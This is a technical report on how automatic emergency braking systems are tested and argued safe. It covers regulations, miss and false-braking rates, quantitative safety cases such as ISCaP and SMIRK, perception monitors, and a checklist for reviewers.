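UN Regulation No. 152 governs the approval of AEB in passenger cars and light vans. The consolidated text in UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024) includes amendments up to a supplement of September 2023. A further supplement took effect in September 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. An earlier series of amendments made the pedestrian test stricter, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* lists its phase-in as starting in May 2024.

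Negotiators are still working on the regulation, and two of the points under discussion affect how near the limit a test comes. One is the requirement to warn the driver 0.8 s before braking. GlobalAutoRegs records a debate in June 2026 about dropping it, a change industry supports. At 50 km/h, a car covers 11.1 m in 0.8 s, so a system that has to warn first must detect the pedestrian at 27.3 m instead of 16.2 m to brake in time.

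The other point is the grip of the test surface. Australia wants the text to say that the nominal friction coefficient is a minimum, and industry objects. Braking from 50 km/h takes 10.9 m with a coefficient of 0.9 and 13.7 m with 0.72, so a grippier track gives the detector almost 3 m more in which to detect the target.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025) reports that Germany proposed work on AEB for pedestrians at night and that several delegations reacted positively.

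The US rule described at the start, FMVSS No. 127, covers pedestrians as well as vehicles. In November 2024, NHTSA corrected an error in the test in which an obstructed pedestrian crosses the road, and in January 2025 it postponed that amendment's effective date. A legal challenge to the standard was on hold in spring 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

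Euro NCAP rates cars for consumers but does not decide whether manufacturers may sell them. Liu and colleagues describe such programmes as tests of whether a particular safety feature works in predefined scenarios, and consider this insufficient for highly automated cars. AEB is a single feature, so predefined scenarios are a sensible basis for testing it, but the results need careful interpretation.

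### What a fixed test point shows about the detector

A pass at one speed gives only a lower limit for the distance at which the system reacted. The example car needs 11.0 m to stop at 40 km/h, 16.2 m at 50 km/h and 22.4 m at 60 km/h. If it stops in time at 50 km/h but not at 60 km/h, and the detector's range does not depend on speed, the system reacts between 16.2 and 22.4 m away. Raising the test speed until the car fails therefore also gives an upper limit, which a series that ends at the last required speed may not provide.

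The distance at which the system reacted can be determined more exactly from a collision than from a pass. If the car hits the target at 20 km/h in the 60 km/h test, full braking began 1.9 m too late, so the system reacted at about 20.4 m. Test bodies should therefore publish impact speeds as well as pass/fail results.

How long the target is in view matters even more. A car at 50 km/h that approaches a stationary vehicle in plain view from 100 m gets about 60 frames, at ten a second, before it has to brake. Suppose one detection is enough to trigger braking. A very poor detector that finds the vehicle in only one frame out of ten, independently each time, would still pass 99.8% of the runs. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car 25 m ahead, the car gets only six frames, and the same detector would fail about half of the runs. The obstructed pedestrian in the US standard is therefore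 a more revealing target than a stationary car on an open road.

A manufacturer who knows the dummy, the speeds and the crossing point can also tune the detector to work at those fixed test points. Small random changes to the distance, the dummy's clothing or the angle of the sun would make this harder, and would also test the neighbourhood assumption.

### Braking for nothing

A system that brakes for everything passes every test with a real obstacle, but braking can also cause a collision, as it did in two of Autoware's low-risk roundabout cases. In all six runs, the car went ahead of a merging vehicle and then slowed from over 4 m/s to about 0.5 m/s, and the other vehicle hit it from behind.

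Braking errors can also come from the zone the system monitors, not just from the detector. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, study a backup system that brakes for objects inside a monitored zone ahead of the car. In a tight bend, a zone that is too wide includes kerbs and parked cars, so the car brakes unnecessarily. If the zone is too narrow along its outer edge, the system picks up a real obstacle too late.

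One solution is to calculate the area that the car's body will sweep along its planned path. In simulated collision scenarios with an obstacle at the outer edge, this was the only one of three zone shapes with which the system detected the obstacle in every trial and prevented every collision. A test for needless braking should therefore include parked cars on the outside of a bend, where the system can detect a car correctly but still wrongly decide to brake.

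### Thirty-three threats and three false alarms

The system in *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, whose braking rule appeared at the start, shows how easily a test can favour one kind of error. The radar finds an object, and the camera confirms it if the share of edge pixels in that part of the image reaches a threshold $\tau$. The rule involves no learning, but $\tau$ works like a detector's confidence threshold.

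*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* reports tests on a golf cart driven at 20 to 30 km/h. The system braked for all 33 staged threats, including pedestrians who emerged from behind parked vehicles. As the table above shows, this result is still consistent with a miss rate as high as 8.7%. It also doesn't establish that the cart always stopped before contact, because the count is of braking events.

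The system braked in all three sessions that had objects beside the path but no threat. The sample is tiny, but if the rate of needless braking in such sessions were below 37%, this result would have a probability of less than 5%. The three sessions are therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the 33 are of its absence.

The 33 ordinary drives do not establish whether the system avoids false alarms. The system braked in 29 of them, and a manual review found a real obstacle in the vehicle's path each time. But an obstacle in the path, such as a car ahead in slow traffic, does not always call for emergency braking. The other four drives contained no close obstacle, so they offered little opportunity for a false alarm.

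### What a stricter threshold costs

The study also labelled 317 image regions, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without, and compared six thresholds. Some of the counts below follow from the reported precision and recall:

| Threshold $\tau$ | Obstacles missed (of 159) | False confirmations (of 158) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0 | 143 |
| 0.025 (used in the cart) | 1 | 80 |
| 0.050 | 28 | 27 |
| 0.080 | 29 | 24 |
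| 0.100 | 34 | 24 |
| 0.150 | 85 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 0.025 to 0.080 removes 56 false confirmations and adds 28 misses. On this sample, the higher threshold is worth it only if a miss is less than twice as bad as a false confirmation, and few people would accept that weighting for emergency braking. The higher threshold looks better by the usual summary measures, with an accuracy of 83% instead of 74%, because accuracy treats both errors as equally bad.

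The trade-off between missed obstacles and false confirmations is different on the road, because the sample contains about as many regions with an obstacle as without, whereas a car passes thousands of signs, kerbs and parked vehicles for every real emergency. At $\tau=0.025$, the camera wrongly confirms half of the empty regions, so it adds little to the radar. No threshold in the table makes both errors rare, so a team in this position needs to improve the check itself rather than adjust the threshold.

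Precision fell from about 77% by day to 27% in the evening, apparently because a smaller share of the evening regions contained obstacles. The study attributes the drop to street lighting and reflections, but the camera's rate of false confirmations was no higher in the evening. The reported figures imply that only 14 of the 92 evening regions contained an obstacle and that the camera wrongly confirmed 38 of the other 78 (49%), compared with 52 to 53% by day. The perfect evening recall is based on only those 14 obstacles and is compatible with a miss rate of up to 19%.

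A more balanced test would include far more runs without a threat. As with the miss rate in a slice of test images, showing that the false-braking rate is below 5% takes 59 independent runs without any braking. Even a 5% rate would be intolerable in a car that passes dozens of parked vehicles on every trip. Staged runs cannot establish a much lower rate at reasonable cost, but a team can run the system in ordinary traffic, disconnected from the brakes, and count how often it would have braked.

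## Combining component evidence into a decision on release

When a manufacturer decides on release, it has miss rates, distance margins, simulated collision probabilities and results from a few dozen track runs. None of these results alone shows that the car is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer connects them in a document called the safety case, a structured argument that splits a claim about the vehicle into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence, such as a test report. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions.

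Safety cases often lack the steps that connect a component's performance to the vehicle's safety. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier template with two sample claims: that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that the detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. That template does not connect the two claims. The paper's own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), connects them with arithmetic, so judgement is needed only where a claim rests on evidence.

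### From a crash to a missed frame

The top claim in ISCaP limits the probability that a randomly chosen frame of driving is a crash caused by misperception. This limit is a risk budget, which the engineer divides among the known hazards, with a remainder for hazards that nobody has identified. The share of a single hazard is

$$\gamma=\gamma_{exposure}\times\gamma_{misses}\times\gamma_{crash}$$

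The three factors limit how often the dangerous situation arises, how often the detector then produces a harmful pattern of errors, and how often that pattern ends in a crash. Evidence on boundary cases applies to the first two factors, because the error-sensitive set defines the dangerous situations and the team measures the detector's errors inside that set.

Salay and colleagues work through one hazard, a stopped car ahead. The approaching car drives at up to 40 km/h and uses PointPillars, a LiDAR-based detector, to process ten frames a second.

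1. Exposure: they assume a stopped car at every intersection, one every 500 m. The car covers 1.11 m per frame, so the exposure is 1.11/500, or 0.0022.
2. Harmful pattern: braking has to be interrupted for 0.48 s, or five frames, to cause a crash. The tracker loses an object only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash takes at least 14 misses in an approach of at most 55 frames.
3. Miss rate per frame: on KITTI, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 normal frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. With 99% confidence limits, these become 6.7% and 11.0%.
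4. Miss rate per approach: if misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 is

$$\sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}p^l(1-p)^{55-l}$$

This gives 0.00115% for normal scenes and 0.206% for crowded ones. Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the limit is 0.00998%. They assume that every such pattern ends in a crash, so the last factor is 1.

The product is $2.2\times10^{-7}$ per frame. The case study does not set a vehicle-level target, but at 36,000 frames an hour this limit would allow about one crash every 126 hours from this hazard alone.

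Almost 90% of the limit comes from crowded scenes, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them, because the sample has only 67 crowded frames and the confidence interval is therefore wide. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the limit for the hazard would fall about ninefold. An engineer can therefore use the calculation to decide where to collect data next.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that misses in different frames are independent. Under the formula, lowering the limit on the miss rate to about 3.1% is enough to reduce this hazard to one crash in ten million hours, a suspiciously easy requirement. The car encounters 80 stopped vehicles an hour, so to meet the same target, the detector can miss only one vehicle in 800 million throughout the approach. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that independence fails for unusual cars, which the detector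 will probably keep missing in all later frames once it has missed them in one, and they propose a separate formula for such cars.

The remainder for unidentified hazards also needs evidence. One proposed starting point is a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. But that list describes crashes of human drivers, so it can omit hazards caused by errors they don't make, such as braking for the shadow of an overpass.

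### From hours between collisions to tolerable misses

ISCaP can also start from a target and work downwards. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) do this for automated driving on motorways in *MTBF Model for AVs*, using the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision. German motorways had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries in 2019, in 252.8 billion kilometres of driving. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one about every 130,000 hours. They suggest an automated car should be 10 to 100 times better than a human driver, which means an MTBF of one to ten million hours.

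Their model multiplies the rate of severe perception errors $\lambda_p$ by the share of driving time $p_S$ in which such an error would cause a collision:

$$\lambda=\lambda_p\,p_S,\qquad MTBF=\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

They estimate $p_S$ from drone recordings of traffic. It is 31% at 80 to 100 km/h, 18% at 100 to 130 km/h and 12% at higher speeds, and the average weighted by driving time is 19.9%. A target of one million hours therefore allows one severe miss every 200,000 hours, or $5\times10^{-6}$ an hour. Confirming that rate directly at 95% confidence would take about 600,000 hours of labelled driving with no severe misses.

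For comparison, Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. Counting every frame as a separate error gives 12.1 errors an hour and an MTBF of 0.4 hours. If each miss counted once, the MTBF would be 2.3 hours. They recognize that the duration of a miss matters and plan to include it in the model. They used PointPillars, an academic detector with a recall of about 90%, only to illustrate the model, and they expect a production system with several sensors to do much better.

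This model also assumes independence, here between perception errors and dangerous situations, but the assumption matters less than in ISCaP. Even if every severe miss happened in a dangerous situation, collisions could not outnumber misses, so the true collision rate is at most five times the estimate.

With AEB, a missed pedestrian leads to a collision only if the driver also fails to brake. A safety case can include the probability of that failure as another factor, which raises the tolerable miss rate but not the tolerable rate of false alarms. Oboril and colleagues leave false alarms out because, at 130 km/h, one that causes a second of hard braking leads to a severe collision only if the next vehicle follows within 20 m. Following that closely is not rare on a busy motorway, so an AEB safety case needs a separate limit on needless braking.

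### SMIRK, a published safety case

SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian AEB that runs in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code and data with a complete safety case for the learned component. They stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that covers a learned component from requirements to deployment and produces 34 pieces of evidence.

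The intended conditions are deliberately narrow: a rural road by day in clear weather, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar reports an object with a time to collision below 4 s, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The main requirements for this check are:

| Distance to the pedestrian | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Within 50 m | at most 7% of pedestrians missed |
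| Within 80 m | 93% accuracy |
| Within 80 m | false positives in at most 0.1% of images |
| Within 80 m | at most one miss in five consecutive images, in 99% of such sequences |
| Within 80 m | position correct to within 50 cm |

The 80 m limit fits the radar rule, because a car at 70 km/h covers 78 m in 4 s. The sequence requirement is stricter than the 7% limit if misses are independent. A detector that misses 7% of the time would then meet it in only 96% of sequences, and would need a miss rate of about 3.3% to reach 99%. But a detector that never detects 1 in 100 pedestrians and always detects the rest meets both requirements. The requirements therefore allow a collision in 1 out of 100 approaches unless the driver brakes.

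Meeting all the perception requirements would not guarantee sensible braking. This version of SMIRK always brakes fully. If it braked 78 m from the pedestrian, with the delay and deceleration used throughout this report, the car would stop 48 m short. That is hard to reconcile with the top-level requirement to brake only when a collision is imminent.

The data consist of 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight human figures. The test is fair because none of the figures in the verification set appear in the training data, but its 1,848 scenarios show only a child, a businesswoman and a road worker. Borg and colleagues report that they validated the 93% threshold in a feasibility analysis and again in system tests. They claim that the evidence is sufficient for this component, but that claim covers at most the simulated road. In *PCICF*, Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) found the single-pedestrian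 scenes unrepresentative of city crossings and added 104 crossing patterns, most of them with several people.

SMIRK has a "safety cage" for unfamiliar inputs. After the network reports a pedestrian, a second network, called an autoencoder, checks whether the image resembles the training data. Rules then remove impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in the air. If the cage rejects the image, the car doesn't brake. Borg and colleagues test the cage with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders that cross the road, and conclude that such simulated negative examples have limited validity.

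The cage can only prevent braking, so it protects against false alarms but can cause the system to miss more pedestrians. For example, the detector might recognise a person in a carnival costume, but the cage might then reject the image as unfamiliar. This choice is based on the hazard analysis, which found that a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but has no chance to counteract needless emergency braking. That reasoning holds only while the driver is watching the road.

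### Decisions that are more reliable than single percepts

A miss rate of 7% is far above any acceptable collision rate. Fränzle and Hein, in *Safer Than Perception*, explain why the vehicle can still be much safer than its detector. The vehicle's decisions combine many percepts (single statements such as "this patch of road is occupied"), and many errors in individual percepts don't change the decision. If the system recognizes only half of an obstacle or mistakes a tyre for a box, it still detects that something is in the way.

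They also show how to rewrite a decision rule so that it tolerates more errors. Suppose the road ahead consists of 15 grid cells and every relevant obstacle covers exactly six of them. The rules "at least one cell is occupied" and "at least six cells are occupied" then give the same answer in every real situation. With faulty percepts, they behave very differently. In the example, the system detects an occupied cell with probability 85% and wrongly reports an empty one as occupied with probability 20%, independently for each cell:

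| Occupied cells required | False positives on an empty road | Detection of one obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 83.3% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

Requiring six cells instead of one cuts false positives by a factor of 16, but the system then misses one obstacle in six. Requiring five cells produces fewer false positives and fewer missed obstacles than relying on a single percept.

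More generally, some patterns of percepts cannot be true, such as a single occupied cell in this example. The designer is free to choose what the rule does when such a pattern appears. Let $x_j$ be 1 if the rule counts impossible pattern $j$ as an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Fränzle and Hein look for the choice that solves

$$\max_x\ b_0+\sum_j b_jx_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_0+\sum_j a_jx_j\le\theta,\quad x_j\in\{0,1\}$$

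Here $a_j$ is the probability of perceiving pattern $j$ when there is no obstacle, $b_j$ is the probability when there is one, and $a_0$ and $b_0$ cover the patterns that can be true. The first sum is the detection rate, and the second is the false-positive rate, which must not exceed the socially accepted limit $\theta$. A false positive here means the rule reports the condition as met when it is not.

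Standard solvers can handle this problem, but the number of patterns doubles with every percept, so the direct method becomes impractical with considerably more than 20 percepts. Grouping equally probable patterns makes the problem smaller. Fränzle and Hein had not finished implementing this and report no experiments.

The programme limits the probability of acting wrongly, which suits overtaking, where doing nothing is usually safe. Applied to AEB, it would limit needless braking but not the miss rate. AEB needs a limit on the miss rate, either instead of the limit on needless braking or in addition to it.

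### When the errors share a cause

Fränzle and Hein state that neighbouring cells will not be independent in practice, but expect the effects to be qualitatively similar. This is optimistic, because if all 15 cells are right or wrong together, the false-positive rate is 20% and the detection rate is 85% for every threshold in the table, and rewriting the rule changes neither rate.

Their remark that the gains grow exponentially with a finer grid also assumes that errors in different cells are independent. If every cell is divided into four, with the same error rates and a detection threshold of 20 of the 60 cells, the calculated false-positive rate falls to about 1% and detection rises to 99.7%, although the camera has recorded nothing new. In reality, a reflection that fills one large cell will fill all four small ones. If reflections fill six or more of the original cells in one empty scene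 out of 1,000, none of the thresholds in the table can bring the false-positive rate below 0.1%, and a finer grid does not change that limit.

The minimum obstacle size is also a safety claim. If a child covers only three cells, the rule that requires six detects the child in about 34% of evaluations, and only because false reports from empty cells bring the count to six. A distant pedestrian also covers few cells, so AEB has to get most of its redundancy from successive frames or a second sensor. Misses in successive frames tend to occur together, so a radar is more useful than extra frames. Radar doesn't depend on light, but both sensors can still fail together, for example when a parked van hides the pedestrian.

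### Checking the argument for gaps

Every number in a safety case can be correct and the conclusion still not follow. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, tested this with an argument about enlarged boxes. Their factors came from the largest errors in the training data, not from a worst-case theorem. The argument had two premises:

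- The training data faithfully represent the conditions of use.
- On the training data, boxes made 1.9 times wider and 1.2 times higher always cover the labelled pedestrian.

The conclusion was that the enlarged boxes always cover the real pedestrian in use. When Cheng and colleagues translated the argument into formal logic and tried to prove it with a theorem prover, the proof failed because the second premise is about labels, while the conclusion is about people. To make the proof succeed, they had to add the premises that every label covers the whole pedestrian and that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

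The added claim about transitivity is trivial, but the one about labels is not, as the misplaced boxes in KITTI showed. SMIRK's data requirements include the claim about labels, since they require every box to contain the entire pedestrian.

The example also shows that methods for combining confidence levels can overstate confidence in a conclusion. If an assessor is 100% confident in both original premises, such a method can give 100% confidence in the conclusion, even though the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat a combined figure only as an upper bound.

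A theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises, not whether the premises are true. In Cheng and colleagues' formal version, the first premise is that any property shared by all training images also holds for every image in use. Being a training image is one such property, so the premise is true only if every image in use is also a training image. They call this an extremely strong condition and chose it for simplicity. The second premise is false if the detector misses even one pedestrian in the training data. A reviewer should therefore use a successful proof to identify exactly which premises still need evidence.

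### Acting on unreliable regions while driving

If tests show that perception is unreliable under certain conditions, the car can watch for those conditions. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a run-time monitor that learns them from data. It describes each image by its weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and similar values, and groups similar images around a typical example $p$. An image with the values $o$ belongs to a group to the degree

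$$\mu(o)=\frac{1}{1+\|o-p\|^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how spread out the group is. Membership is therefore fuzzy: it fades with distance from the typical example instead of ending at a sharp boundary.

The monitor learned ten groups from 6,127 street images and predicted that the detector would be unreliable in two of them: dark, low-contrast city streets at night and certain overcast city scenes by day. Salvi and colleagues exclude both from the permitted conditions, which leaves 87% of the validation images. The monitor keeps running within the permitted conditions, and the car ignores the detector's output whenever the monitor predicts an error.

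They compared it with four other monitors on hazardous misses of a stopped car ahead. All figures are shares of images:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught | Needless rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

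(The caught and uncaught misses should add up to the same total for every monitor. They don't, so the figures are approximate.)

The fuzzy monitor rarely interferes, but it caught none of the hazardous misses, so this comparison doesn't support the abstract's claim of a better increase in safety. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little left to gain once they had excluded the unreliable conditions. The sample is also small. Hazardous misses made up 0.5% of the remaining images, or about 11, and catching none of 11 is compatible with a true catch rate of up to 24%. The neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses but also rejected 77% of the other images. Rejecting 77% of images at random would catch 77% of the misses.

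They also filled in the ISCaP template for the same hazard and got a limit of $5.1\times10^{-4}$ per frame, over 2,000 times the limit of Salay and colleagues. The detectors and recordings differ, but most of the gap comes from how each analysis converts between per-frame and per-approach rates. Salvi and colleagues count every missed frame as a crash, whereas Salay and colleagues require 14 independent misses. The correct assumption is presumably somewhere between the two, and a reviewer who sees only the final number cannot tell which one was used.

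A monitor also needs a safe response to trigger. An automated car can slow down or hand control to the driver. If an AEB system switches off on dark streets, the driver loses help where pedestrians are hardest to see. It would be better to rely more on the radar there, or at least to tell the driver that pedestrian detection is unavailable.

Developers can set the rejection threshold with a risk-coverage curve, which shows how the error rate among accepted inputs falls as the monitor rejects more inputs. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) uses this curve to connect a network's performance with safety requirements. For AEB, the curve should show dangerous misses separately, because a monitor can improve the overall error rate without catching any of them.

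### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. A detector that works as designed but misses a pedestrian falls under ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Borg and colleagues describe its process, based on a draft of the standard. The manufacturer specifies the function, analyses its risks and identifies the conditions that could trigger hazardous behaviour. It then verifies that the system copes with the known hazardous scenarios, looks for unknown ones, and estimates how likely the remaining unknown ones are. If the remaining risk is too high, the manufacturer must modify the function and repeat the process. The process covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

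Gu and colleagues cite an example from the standard of an unknown hazardous scenario, in which a detection algorithm ignores a person on a skateboard because they move faster than the pedestrians in the training data. This is the same kind of boundary case as the child on a kick scooter, and a test set without disputed labels would probably not contain it.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to Gu and colleagues, it goes into more detail about whether training and test data are sufficient and diverse, for example in people's size, age and pose.

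Under both documents, the manufacturer must still decide how much evidence is enough. Borg and colleagues note that standards such as ISO 21448 require each organization to collect the evidence and argue that it suffices. Henriksson, writing when ISO/PAS 8800 was still in preparation, objected that the two documents do not explain how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning. Little can therefore be inferred about a braking system's miss rate from its compliance with ISO 21448.

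### A checklist for the reviewer

The order matters, because a failure at an early step can make the later ones pointless.

1. Find the vehicle-level target and its unit. If the case contains no number, send it back.
2. Check that missed pedestrians and needless braking have separate budgets, and that something is left for hazards nobody has identified.
3. Ask how the exposure figures were obtained, and whether they assume that the driver will brake.
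4. Follow one number from the target down to a test report and recalculate every step.
5. Wherever the calculation multiplies probabilities, add a small share of pedestrians whom the detector never sees. Work out which share would break the target, and ask for evidence that the true share is smaller.
6. Count independent people and approaches instead of frames. Find the claim that contributes most to the total risk and check its sample first.
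7. Ask who decided what was in the images, how disputed shapes were counted, and whether the labelled boxes cover the whole person.
8. Write out the premises of each step and look for a change of subject, such as from labels to people or from training images to the road.
9. For each monitor, compare the share of dangerous misses it catches with the share of good outputs it rejects. Check what the car does after a rejection.
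10. Compare the software version in the tests with the one for release. In ISCaP, retraining the detector directly affects only the frame-level claims, but those have to be measured again.
11. Approve the release, restrict the conditions of use or require a change to the function. Record the remaining risk and the name of the person who accepts it.
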